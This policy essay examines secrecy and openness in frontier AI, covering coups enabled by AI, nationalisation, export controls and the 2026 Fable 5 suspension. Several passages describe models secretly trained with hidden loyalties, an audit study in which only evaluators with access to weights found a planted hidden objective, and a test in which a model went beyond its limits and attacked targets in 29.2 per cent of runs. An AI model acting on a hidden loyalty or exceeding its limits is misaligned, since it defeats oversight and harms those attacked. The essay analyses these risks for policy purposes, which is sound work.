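A government can set terms for a developer only if it knows what the developer has built. Secrecy can therefore help a firm or a state gain monopoly power. It can also help a few people inside that firm or state keep that power for themselves.

### How a few people could gain control

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, argues against secret development in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Two other works from 2025 describe similar dangers: *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the safety organisation Apollo Research. Their shared argument has roughly four premises:

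1. Advanced AI can do work for which anyone seizing power has so far needed many willing people.
2. A few people decide who uses the strongest system and what they use it for.
3. Outsiders don't know what the system can do, or even that it exists.
4. Without that knowledge, staff, boards, courts, legislatures and rivals cannot stop those few people in time.

People who want to seize a country need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse. A coup in Moscow failed in August 1991 partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems could replace such people and obey whoever controls the systems.

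They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone, and it might pass that loyalty on to the models it helps to build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Secrecy is essential to a hidden loyalty and makes exclusive access easier to keep, but a head of state with enough support could build a loyal AI workforce openly.

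The premise that AI could replace an army or a civil service is a forecast, since nobody has yet shown that it could. A small group could also abuse a less capable system. Kokotajlo gives the example of project leaders who fear going on trial for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

### How many people would know

Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expects the delay to grow as companies approach AGI, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. A few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the latest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials from the US executive branch would read their reports and decide what to do.

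The decisions he lists are political as well as technical. The group would have to decide whether the military could use the system, whether the security team could use it to look for leakers, and whom the system should obey if the company and the government disagreed.

Large secret projects tend to leak because many people know about them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Reports about Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, also led to protests, and Google dropped it. Kokotajlo expects AI to make such leaks less likely because it can do much of the research itself.

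Suppose each person who knows about a project has an independent 2 per cent chance of going public. The chance that at least one does is 99.8 per cent with 300 people and 45 per cent with 30. Real insiders influence each other, so the numbers are only illustrative, but a project that needs a tenth as many people is much easier to hide.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows that staff can have a lot of power over a laboratory. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. The employees used their power to restore a leader rather than restrain one, but their threat worked because OpenAI could not function without them. The same threat would be much weaker at a laboratory where AI did most of the work.

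The same crisis shows how little a board may know about what its company is doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board that depends on managers for information could know even less about a model used only inside the company, because there would be no public launch to reveal it.

### Why a government might not stop it

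A court can act only when someone brings a case, and a legislature cannot regulate a system it doesn't know about. The executive branch is more likely to know. Kokotajlo argues that even project leaders with the worst intentions would want to tell the White House. If they didn't tell the president and an employee then spoke out, he might shut the project down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and asked for help keeping it from China, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

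The White House could also help to prevent leaks or discredit leakers. It would lack the expertise to check the company's safety claims, and would hesitate to consult many outsiders because any of them might leak. In this account, telling one part of the government makes the project less accountable, because those who know about it also have the most power to silence others.

This argument depends on the president and the company wanting the same thing, and they might not. An official who learned of a system powerful enough to threaten the government would have a strong reason to take it away from the company. The president might also tell congressional leaders or the armed forces, whose cooperation he would need.

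Hiding a very capable system may also be harder than Kokotajlo expects. Outsiders can see large data centres, and investors ask what their money is buying. Kokotajlo concedes that secrecy would be difficult if an AI had to learn from millions of interactions with customers. A company that depends on revenue has a reason to sell its best model soon after building it. But outsiders can't tell from any of this what a company is running on its chips on a particular day. A company whose AI could make money in other ways, such as by trading, would also need fewer customers.

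### The case for secrecy

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that is unsure about a model has a reason to wait to publish it until it understands the model better or other people have had time to prepare. Publication also gives the model to governments that already have armies and secret police. The people best placed to use a published model for a coup may be those who already command troops, so someone who fears coups has a reason to keep some models unpublished.

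Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also used to work at OpenAI, argues for much stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks the leading laboratories protect their discoveries so badly that they are in effect giving them to China. He compares the value of their secret methods to that of a computer cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He thinks the United States would have time to make the technology safe only if it entered the final stage with a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months.

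Kokotajlo used to hold a similar view. He thought openness would cause an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power, and that the best protection was for good people to win first. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

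Anthropic has practised a moderate form of secrecy. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said that it published safety research but generally not research that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

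Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude may have delayed the race a little, but it did not prevent it: OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies hurried to respond. The episode shows that a leading laboratory could keep a strong model to itself for months. Anthropic says it had good reasons, but a laboratory with worse reasons could have done the same.

A developer can keep its weights, code and methods secret to prevent theft while still telling the public what its model can do. Kokotajlo thinks project leaders will exaggerate the harm from disclosing capabilities. He thinks the harm is less than they will claim because China will probably learn about the capabilities by spying anyway. He has also said that security experts at major laboratories told him Chinese intelligence had probably already infiltrated the laboratories.

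His argument is weaker for domestic competitors. Another American company probably can't spy as well as a foreign intelligence service, so it could learn something new from an announcement, such as that a difficult approach works. Disclosure therefore has a real downside if a short lead over other American companies is what allows the leader to be careful.

### One project or several

The most extreme way to protect secrets is to put all the leading work into one closely guarded project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examine what would happen if Western countries did this, probably with heavy US government involvement.

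A single project would give thieves fewer targets. Suppose three projects have similar models, and each model has an independent 30 per cent chance of being stolen. The chance that at least one is stolen is 66 per cent. If one project replaced the three and was as secure as each of them, the chance would be 30 per cent. It might be lower if the government helped to guard the project, or higher if the merged project employed many more people or attracted more attackers.

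A single project would also end the race among Western companies and could combine their chips and staff. However, Hadshar and Davidson think it might increase bureaucracy and reduce innovation, and they are unsure whether it would calm or intensify competition with China.

The main worry about merging AI projects is that it concentrates power. If there were three projects and the leaders of one tried to seize control, they would face two others with comparable AI, and a government could turn to those two for help. If there were only one project, nobody outside it would have comparable AI. Merging projects to make theft less likely therefore also removes one of the main defences against the merged project's own leaders.

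Forethought describes the overall effect as very unclear but tentatively guesses that centralising AI development would be bad because it would concentrate power. It presents the piece as a rough research note. It recommends working to make either arrangement go well instead of making a single project more likely. For a single project, that could mean giving Congress, the courts and allied governments their own experts and access to the AI. For several projects, it could mean better security, so that one careless company does not lose the secrets of all of them.

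### Nationalisation depends on what is open

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of AGI development before the end of the decade, and thinks it should. He trusts a military chain of command, laws and elected officials more than the internal rules of a start-up. The comparison is fair to the extent that a president, unlike a chief executive, faces elections and courts.

But a secret government project would avoid many of those checks. US law already allows a president to limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders. These leaders cannot discuss what they hear and may have no technical staff cleared to help them, so they would find it hard to judge whether an AI was loyal to the constitution or to the person who ordered it.

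Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make governments more likely to nationalise AI projects, because officials can see when and where to step in. He expects openness about science and source code to make nationalisation less likely, since seizing one laboratory does not give a government control of the technology if many groups in several countries can build similar systems. Open research may also foster a research culture more hostile to control by governments or companies.

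A government that wants control has to notice the decisive system in time, and it has to gain control by seizing the project. So

P(government gains control) = P(it notices in time) × P(seizing the project is enough, given that it notices)

These invented numbers illustrate how the two kinds of openness combine:

| What developers disclose | Government notices in time | Seizing the project is enough | Government gains control |
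|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Capabilities only | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Capabilities, science and code | 80% | 30% | 24% |

In this example, government control is about equally likely under full secrecy and full openness, for opposite reasons. It is by far the most likely when everyone knows what the system can do but only one developer can build it. Kokotajlo recommends something close to this. He would let the public know what the latest systems can do but keep the weights away from terrorists.

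His proposal could therefore reduce the danger from a secretive company while increasing the chance that a state ends up in control. But an open takeover is easier to resist than a secret partnership. If everyone knows what the government is seizing, the company can sue, legislators can attach conditions and voters can object. Where the courts and the legislature still work, someone who fears a few people acting in secret might accept a greater chance of nationalisation in return for that scrutiny. In a dictatorship, disclosure would mainly help the ruler work out what to take.

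### Who received access in 2026

Companies handled three powerful systems in 2026 in ways that lie between full secrecy and full release.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the public. It said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, to the non-profit Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

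OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking capabilities more tightly than access to the model itself. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI said it planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

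On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts but did not release the model that produced them. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

| System | Who could use it | Who chose them | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Large technology companies, a bank and maintainers of important software | Anthropic | Ordinary customers and most smaller firms |
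| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions | A small group of testers | OpenAI | Other customers, who get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematical model | OpenAI, which published results from it | OpenAI | Outside mathematicians, who can check the results but cannot pose their own problems |

In all three cases the company announced its system. This counts against the premise that outsiders would not know, but only weakly, because a hidden system would not appear in the table. The cases support the premise about control much better, because a private company decided who could use the system and nobody outside could appeal.

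The Mythos programme mostly favoured established organisations. A large bank could search its software for weaknesses with a tool that a smaller competitor could not buy. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for choosing these organisations, since repairing a flaw in Linux or a popular browser protects everyone who uses that software. A start-up that sold its own security software benefited less, because its largest competitors might be working with a better model.

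The mathematical results are an example of openness about capabilities alone. Outsiders could learn that the model could prove difficult theorems, but a collection of successes does not show how often it failed, what it cost to run or what else it could do. Governments would have to ask OpenAI whether it was also good at designing weapons.

### Disclosure without release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model before public release. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. An AI can be dangerous while still inside the company, because someone might steal it or insiders might misuse it. A rule that requires disclosure only at release would also miss a model that a company never releases.

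Kokotajlo proposes rules that would apply earlier, once a company's internal models reached a certain score on agreed tests. The company would then have to publish the best results any of its models had achieved and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also have to publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believed it was not endangering the public, and let its employees criticise the document without asking permission.

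He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety. Bostrom gives a reason to think outsiders would help more with safety than with capabilities. Developers find out quickly if their AI fails to do a task, but they can believe for a long time that it is safe without being proved wrong. Outsiders who don't share their optimism can correct that. Bostrom makes an exception for an unusually careful and altruistic group, because less conscientious outsiders might weaken its focus on safety.

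A company could avoid the proposed disclosure by delaying the tests that trigger it or by training its models in a way that keeps their scores low. Ten thousand researchers would include some who worked for rivals or foreign governments, and they could use the model's answers to train their own models. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner and that the same tiny group would still make the final decisions. Disclosure would only give the rest of society a chance to object.

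California has adopted a weaker form of disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement covers models that are not on sale, but the public does not see the summaries, and the office has to trust the company's own assessment because it receives only a summary.

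Who receives the information also matters. In a disagreement Bostrom describes, technocrats might want to inform only selected experts and officials, because they fear that a wide public debate would do to AI what they think it did to genetically modified crops in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy reply that programmers, chief executives and government insiders may serve their own interests. If the aim is to stop a few people from taking control, a report that goes only to the executive branch could be worse than no report, for the reasons Kokotajlo gives about the White House. Also sending it to legislators from several parties and to independent agencies would make it harder for one official to suppress.

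### Outsiders inside the laboratory

An evaluator who works inside a company can examine a model without the company publishing its weights. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators outside the laboratories have found problems that customers would want to know about. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of it in simulations, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model went beyond the limits it had been given and, without being asked, attacked targets by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began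 to release Astra, so customers started using the model before the public knew the result.

How much evaluators can discover about a model depends on their access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. The experiment was small and the researchers had planted the aim themselves, whereas someone hiding a loyalty for political reasons would try harder to conceal it. But the result suggests that evaluators who can only talk to a model probably can't rule out a secret loyalty.

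Embedded evaluators also add people whose careers do not depend on the company. In the earlier example, 30 insiders who each had a 2 per cent chance of going public gave a 45 per cent chance that the secret would come out. If ten evaluators joined them, each with a 20 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the overall chance would rise to 94 per cent. It would stay at 45 per cent if the evaluators had signed contracts not to speak and honoured them.

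The promises by Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so either company could end the arrangement when it had the most to hide. A law could prevent that by giving evaluators a right to stay, access to every model in internal use, and a duty to report to more than one branch of government. It would be harder to apply to a secret state project, because the government could decide which evaluators received security clearance and whom they could tell.

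## How openness and secrecy shift power between states

When a laboratory discloses its work so that evaluators and legislators can check it, foreign rivals may learn from it too. The simplest prediction is therefore that secrecy helps the leading state and openness helps the states behind it. A follower can save years of research by reading what others publish, and a leader that publishes gives away more than it gets back.

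How much the leading state gives away depends on what it publishes. The United States has roughly 16 times China's compute. If its methods also got twice as much out of each chip, it would have 97 per cent of the two countries' combined effective computing power while those methods stayed secret, and 94 per cent once China had them too. Publishing model weights gives away more, because anyone who downloads a finished model benefits from the compute used to train it, which is what a country with few chips lacks.

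### Why a leader might want its models used widely

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through their whole economy rather than by being first. In his account, the United States overtook Britain partly because it had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machine tools to use across industries. Germany led in chemistry but gained less from it. A century later, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms made wider use of computers.

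A small example shows how this could make openness pay for a leader. Suppose a country's gain from AI is the ability of the best model it can get, multiplied by the share of its firms that use the model well. The numbers are invented:

| | Leader keeps its best model closed | Leader publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 × 20% = 20 | 100 × 35% = 35 |
| Follower | 70 × 40% = 28 | 95 × 40% = 38 |

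The leader's gain rises from 71 to 92 per cent of the follower's, even though the follower now has a much better model. If the leader's ability and the follower's rate of use stay the same, publishing helps the leader catch up in this way whenever

leader's use after / leader's use before > follower's ability after / follower's ability before

Here the leader's use grows by 75 per cent and the follower's ability by 36 per cent. If publishing raised the leader's use only to 25 per cent, the leader's gain would be only 66 per cent of the follower's.

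A smaller rise is quite possible, because a closed model can also spread widely. Anthropic has said that hundreds of millions of people had access to one of its closed models. Publishing a model's weights adds users only where price, privacy or the wish to modify the model had kept firms from using a closed one. Ding's cases also took decades, so they give little reassurance to a state whose rival could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage.

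*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, applies a similar argument to American policy. It contends that having the best models isn't enough for the United States, because developers who want a model they can download and modify increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek. It attributes this partly to American companies releasing open models too irregularly for anyone to plan around the next one. It therefore proposes that companies should have to release open models on a predictable schedule to qualify for the antitrust safe harbour.

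### What a follower gets from giving models away

A country that is behind in AI can be the one that publishes its models. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls openness China's "secret sauce". By publishing weights and designs, Chinese companies gave up revenue but won trust, brand recognition and users around the world. A closed model from a little-known Chinese start-up would have had to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers who had no particular reason to trust it.

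The benefit to the Chinese state is less obvious. A Brazilian company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends no money or data to China, and Beijing can't switch the model off. But the company will probably build tools around Qwen and want the next version, and other customers will rent Alibaba's servers. The Chinese government has legal authority over Alibaba, so it could influence what the next version contains and who receives it.

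Free models can make other countries dependent on them, which makes a later restriction effective. China would gain little by threatening to withhold its models if nobody used them. A state that catches up also has more to lose if others copy its work, so it may support openness while it is behind and restrict it as it nears the lead. This prediction is hard to test on only two great powers, because governments in different positions can still make the same choice for other reasons, such as fear of misuse.

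### The United States after Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 forced the US government to consider what to do about foreign open-weight models, which is a separate question from whether Americans should publish their own. A leading state that keeps its own models closed can still benefit from a rival's free ones, but the rival's models may take customers from its companies.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in a post that the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that did this. Kratsios's post made people in the industry fear a ban on open-weight models. On 24 July, a coalition of companies published an open letter defending open weights as good for competition. Shepard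 and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that OpenAI joined this effort, although it earns most of its money from closed models and has itself accused Chinese companies of distillation.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the company was lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors that threatened its business. On 27 July Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He had refused to sign because he disagreed with the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He asked for strong controls on chips, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for open and closed models alike.

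Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic's business, and the letter's would help Nvidia's, so motives don't show which side is right. Mandatory testing would be hard to enforce on a foreign open-weight model. The United States could forbid American cloud companies to host a model that had not passed, but people elsewhere could still download it.

A ban would also hurt the United States, because open models are much cheaper. If higher prices led American firms to use less AI while foreign firms kept using cheap Chinese models, the ban would weaken the country in the way Ding's theory describes. China could also retaliate. On the day Amodei replied, it threatened to answer any American penalties with its own.

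The government had not cut Americans off from Chinese model weights by September, when open-weight models processed most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. Sanctions were still only a possibility in mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The administration acted on computing power instead. Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in other countries through remote access, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on the practice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s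 at about 15,800 units each. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about seven months, not counting the experiments that come before it.

The same rule formally rescinded the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had already said it would not enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled weight exports for the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. So the United States moved away from a general control on weights and toward tighter control of the chips that followers need to train their own models.

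But its policy on chips has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. In November leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Selling chips raises the same dilemma as sharing models, because the seller gains customers and influence but helps a rival catch up.

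Congress has also considered promoting American open models. In early September it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The bill would promote the use of qualifying open models at home and abroad and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". Global Times called this a double standard.

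The bill is much milder than a ban because a public warning leaves companies free to use a Chinese model. Both chambers have little time to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If they don't, the bill lapses, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after their victories in the November midterm elections.

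American policy only partly fits the simple prediction. The government has used its strongest advantage, computing power, to hold China back, and the best American models remain closed. But much of American industry and some members of Congress want more open American models because they fear losing the world's developers to China.

### China's draft controls on weights

Xi Jinping made open source part of China's diplomacy in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative called on countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies to the public under open-source terms. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, promised to support open-source communities as part of its plan to spread AI through the economy. At the time China was clearly a follower in AI, so its support fitted the simple prediction that followers favor openness.

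On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. The draft would prohibit exports of six of the 23 and require a licence for the other 17, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, explains. For large models the licence would cover the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and techniques for making training and use more efficient. It would apply to a model that met any one of three conditions:

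- Its training took at least 100 trillion trillion calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, specialised skills, amount of use, safety or training efficiency.

By 20 October no released Chinese model had met the first condition, according to ChinaTalk. The largest training runs came to about a fifth of the threshold. Four recent models had at least 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek and Z.ai had models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to reach 2 trillion. A developer could try to avoid the second condition by building a slightly smaller model.

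The third condition is the broadest and vaguest. The draft doesn't specify which ranking to use, and rankings often differ. Kimi K3 would still have narrowly qualified on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-September. A less capable model could qualify because many people used it.

Two further rules depend on the data used to train a model. The draft would ban exports of models that are trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as a service. Models trained on "important data", a broader category, would need a licence unless an exception applied. One exception covers models whose training data is no more than 0.1 per cent important data, provided the developer also meets several safety conditions. These rules could apply even if the data never left China.

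### What the draft leaves open

The draft treats the same model differently depending on how foreigners get it:

| How foreigners get a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They download weights that are already public | No control |
| The developer exports open-source technology that is not yet public | Simplified procedures, such as an automatic licence |
| They use it through an app, website or online service | No control |
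| The developer runs it on its own servers abroad | Possibly an automatic licence |
| The developer supplies unpublished weights to a foreign company | An ordinary licence |

These exemptions suggest China wants open source to continue. The Commerce Ministry has said companies could still export the great majority of AI technologies freely. It justified the controls by citing misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

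Today Moonshot can publish a model when it likes. Under the draft, even with an automatic licence, it might have to tell the government first, and the government could later make the licence less automatic. The draft controls transfers of weights but not online services. If the government made licences for weights hard to get, foreigners could keep using the best Chinese models only as a service, which China could cut off.

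Part of the package took effect on 16 October. Companies must now register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. Registration applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the list that came with a registration requirement, and thinks the government is collecting information before it decides what to license.

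The rule about foreign control follows a fight over Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad. The licence requirement stops an American giant from acquiring a Chinese challenger's technology, but it also gives the Chinese state more power over its own challengers.

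Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Five days later, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, reported that the list of controlled technologies and the activities that companies must register were both unsettled. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the list a proposal. The draft gives Chinese developers a reason to publish large models quickly, because weights that are public before the rules take effect would stay exempt. A wave of Chinese releases in late 2026 would therefore not show that China was becoming more open.

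The top-ten condition comes close to protecting models simply because they are good, as one would expect from a follower that thinks it is catching up. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property affects national security, so fear of misuse is probably not the only motive. But Chinese models may recently have been falling further behind the best American ones, so China may be preparing for leadership more than responding to it. Bargaining is another possible motive. ChinaTalk describes the export list as a set of dependencies that China can use as weapons, and until recently most additions concerned materials such as rare earths, which other countries buy mainly from China.

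The United States and China have each so far been strictest about what others most need from them. The United States restricts chips, and China, which leads in open models, has now proposed controlling them. A state can be ahead in one part of AI and behind in another, so "leader" and "follower" may describe its position on chips or model weights better than its position overall.

### Who cut off Claude Fable 5

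Countries without frontier laboratories have to get advanced AI from someone else. In June 2026, many of them learned what can happen when they get it as a service.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations that used it for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Anthropic turned off both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government ordered the company that day to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

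A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It required Anthropic to get the department's permission before giving any foreign national access. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model. The department imposed it by private letter, and a source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

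Accounts differ on the reason for the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), an article in a South Korean newspaper, says the letter warned about organisations linked to China. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, so the order removed no authorised access there, but it did cut off legitimate users in allied countries.

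Americans regained access first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected US companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had clearance to release Mythos 5 to US organisations. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the administration had approved.

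The order was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights. Publishing them on 9 June would have protected foreign users from the US government, but nobody could have withdrawn the model if the flaw had been serious.

### How other countries reacted

The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said the suspension showed that others could at any moment disconnect infrastructure they controlled. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether Britain's dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a danger. In India, people proposed a national AI fund of $5 billion a year and called for more use of open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). The fund would be large for a public research programme but only a tenth of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute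 in 2026.

A leading state that uses its control over closed models gives other countries a reason to avoid them. Critics of the suspension said it also gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)).

Customers seem to have been less alarmed than politicians. Use of Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway recovered, though mostly through new teams, and Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that European companies still put performance ahead of independence from foreign technology. But the suspension lasted less than three weeks, and customers still had other good models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A longer suspension of every leading American model would better test how much foreign users mind.

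### Countries that build on Chinese weights

Some countries have tried to gain independence by adapting open-weight models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes a family of models called Sea-Lion for the languages of Southeast Asia. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 the Japanese companies ELYZA and ABEJA also released Japanese-language models built on Qwen. ABEJA developed its model under GENIAC, a Japanese government programme that supports domestic AI.

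Singapore and Japan can keep using these models whatever China does next. They can run them on their own servers, keep sensitive data within their borders, and train the models further on local languages. When Singapore changed suppliers, it kept the Southeast Asian text it had collected, which it could use to train any model.

But a government that pays for a national model built on Qwen still depends on Alibaba for much of the model's ability. The model may also inherit unwanted features. Chinese developers have to follow their government's content rules. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A buyer can test for such problems and train some of them away, but would struggle to prove that none remain.

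A country that has a copy of the weights also needs chips to run them. Singapore's Qwen-based model is small enough to run on modest hardware, but Kimi K3 needs dozens of advanced chips. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A Southeast Asian country could therefore depend on China for the next model and on the United States for the chips to run it.

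### Losing a service or losing updates

A country that relies on a foreign AI service can lose access to it within hours. If it has downloaded the model's weights instead, it can keep using the model after the supplier stops publishing new ones, but the model will gradually become out of date.

Suppose open-weight models are L months behind the best closed ones when the supplier stops, and the country can accept being D months behind. If it can't improve the model at all, it falls one month further behind every month. If it can make progress at a fraction f of the frontier's speed, it falls behind more slowly. The time until the model is too old is

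(D − L) / (1 − f)

A country that is four months behind the frontier when it is cut off, and can tolerate being 12 months behind, has eight months to find another supplier if it makes no progress of its own, or 16 if it advances half as fast as the frontier. Training foreign weights on local data may therefore be useful even if the result is not much better than the original, because it gives local engineers practice they would need after a cut-off.

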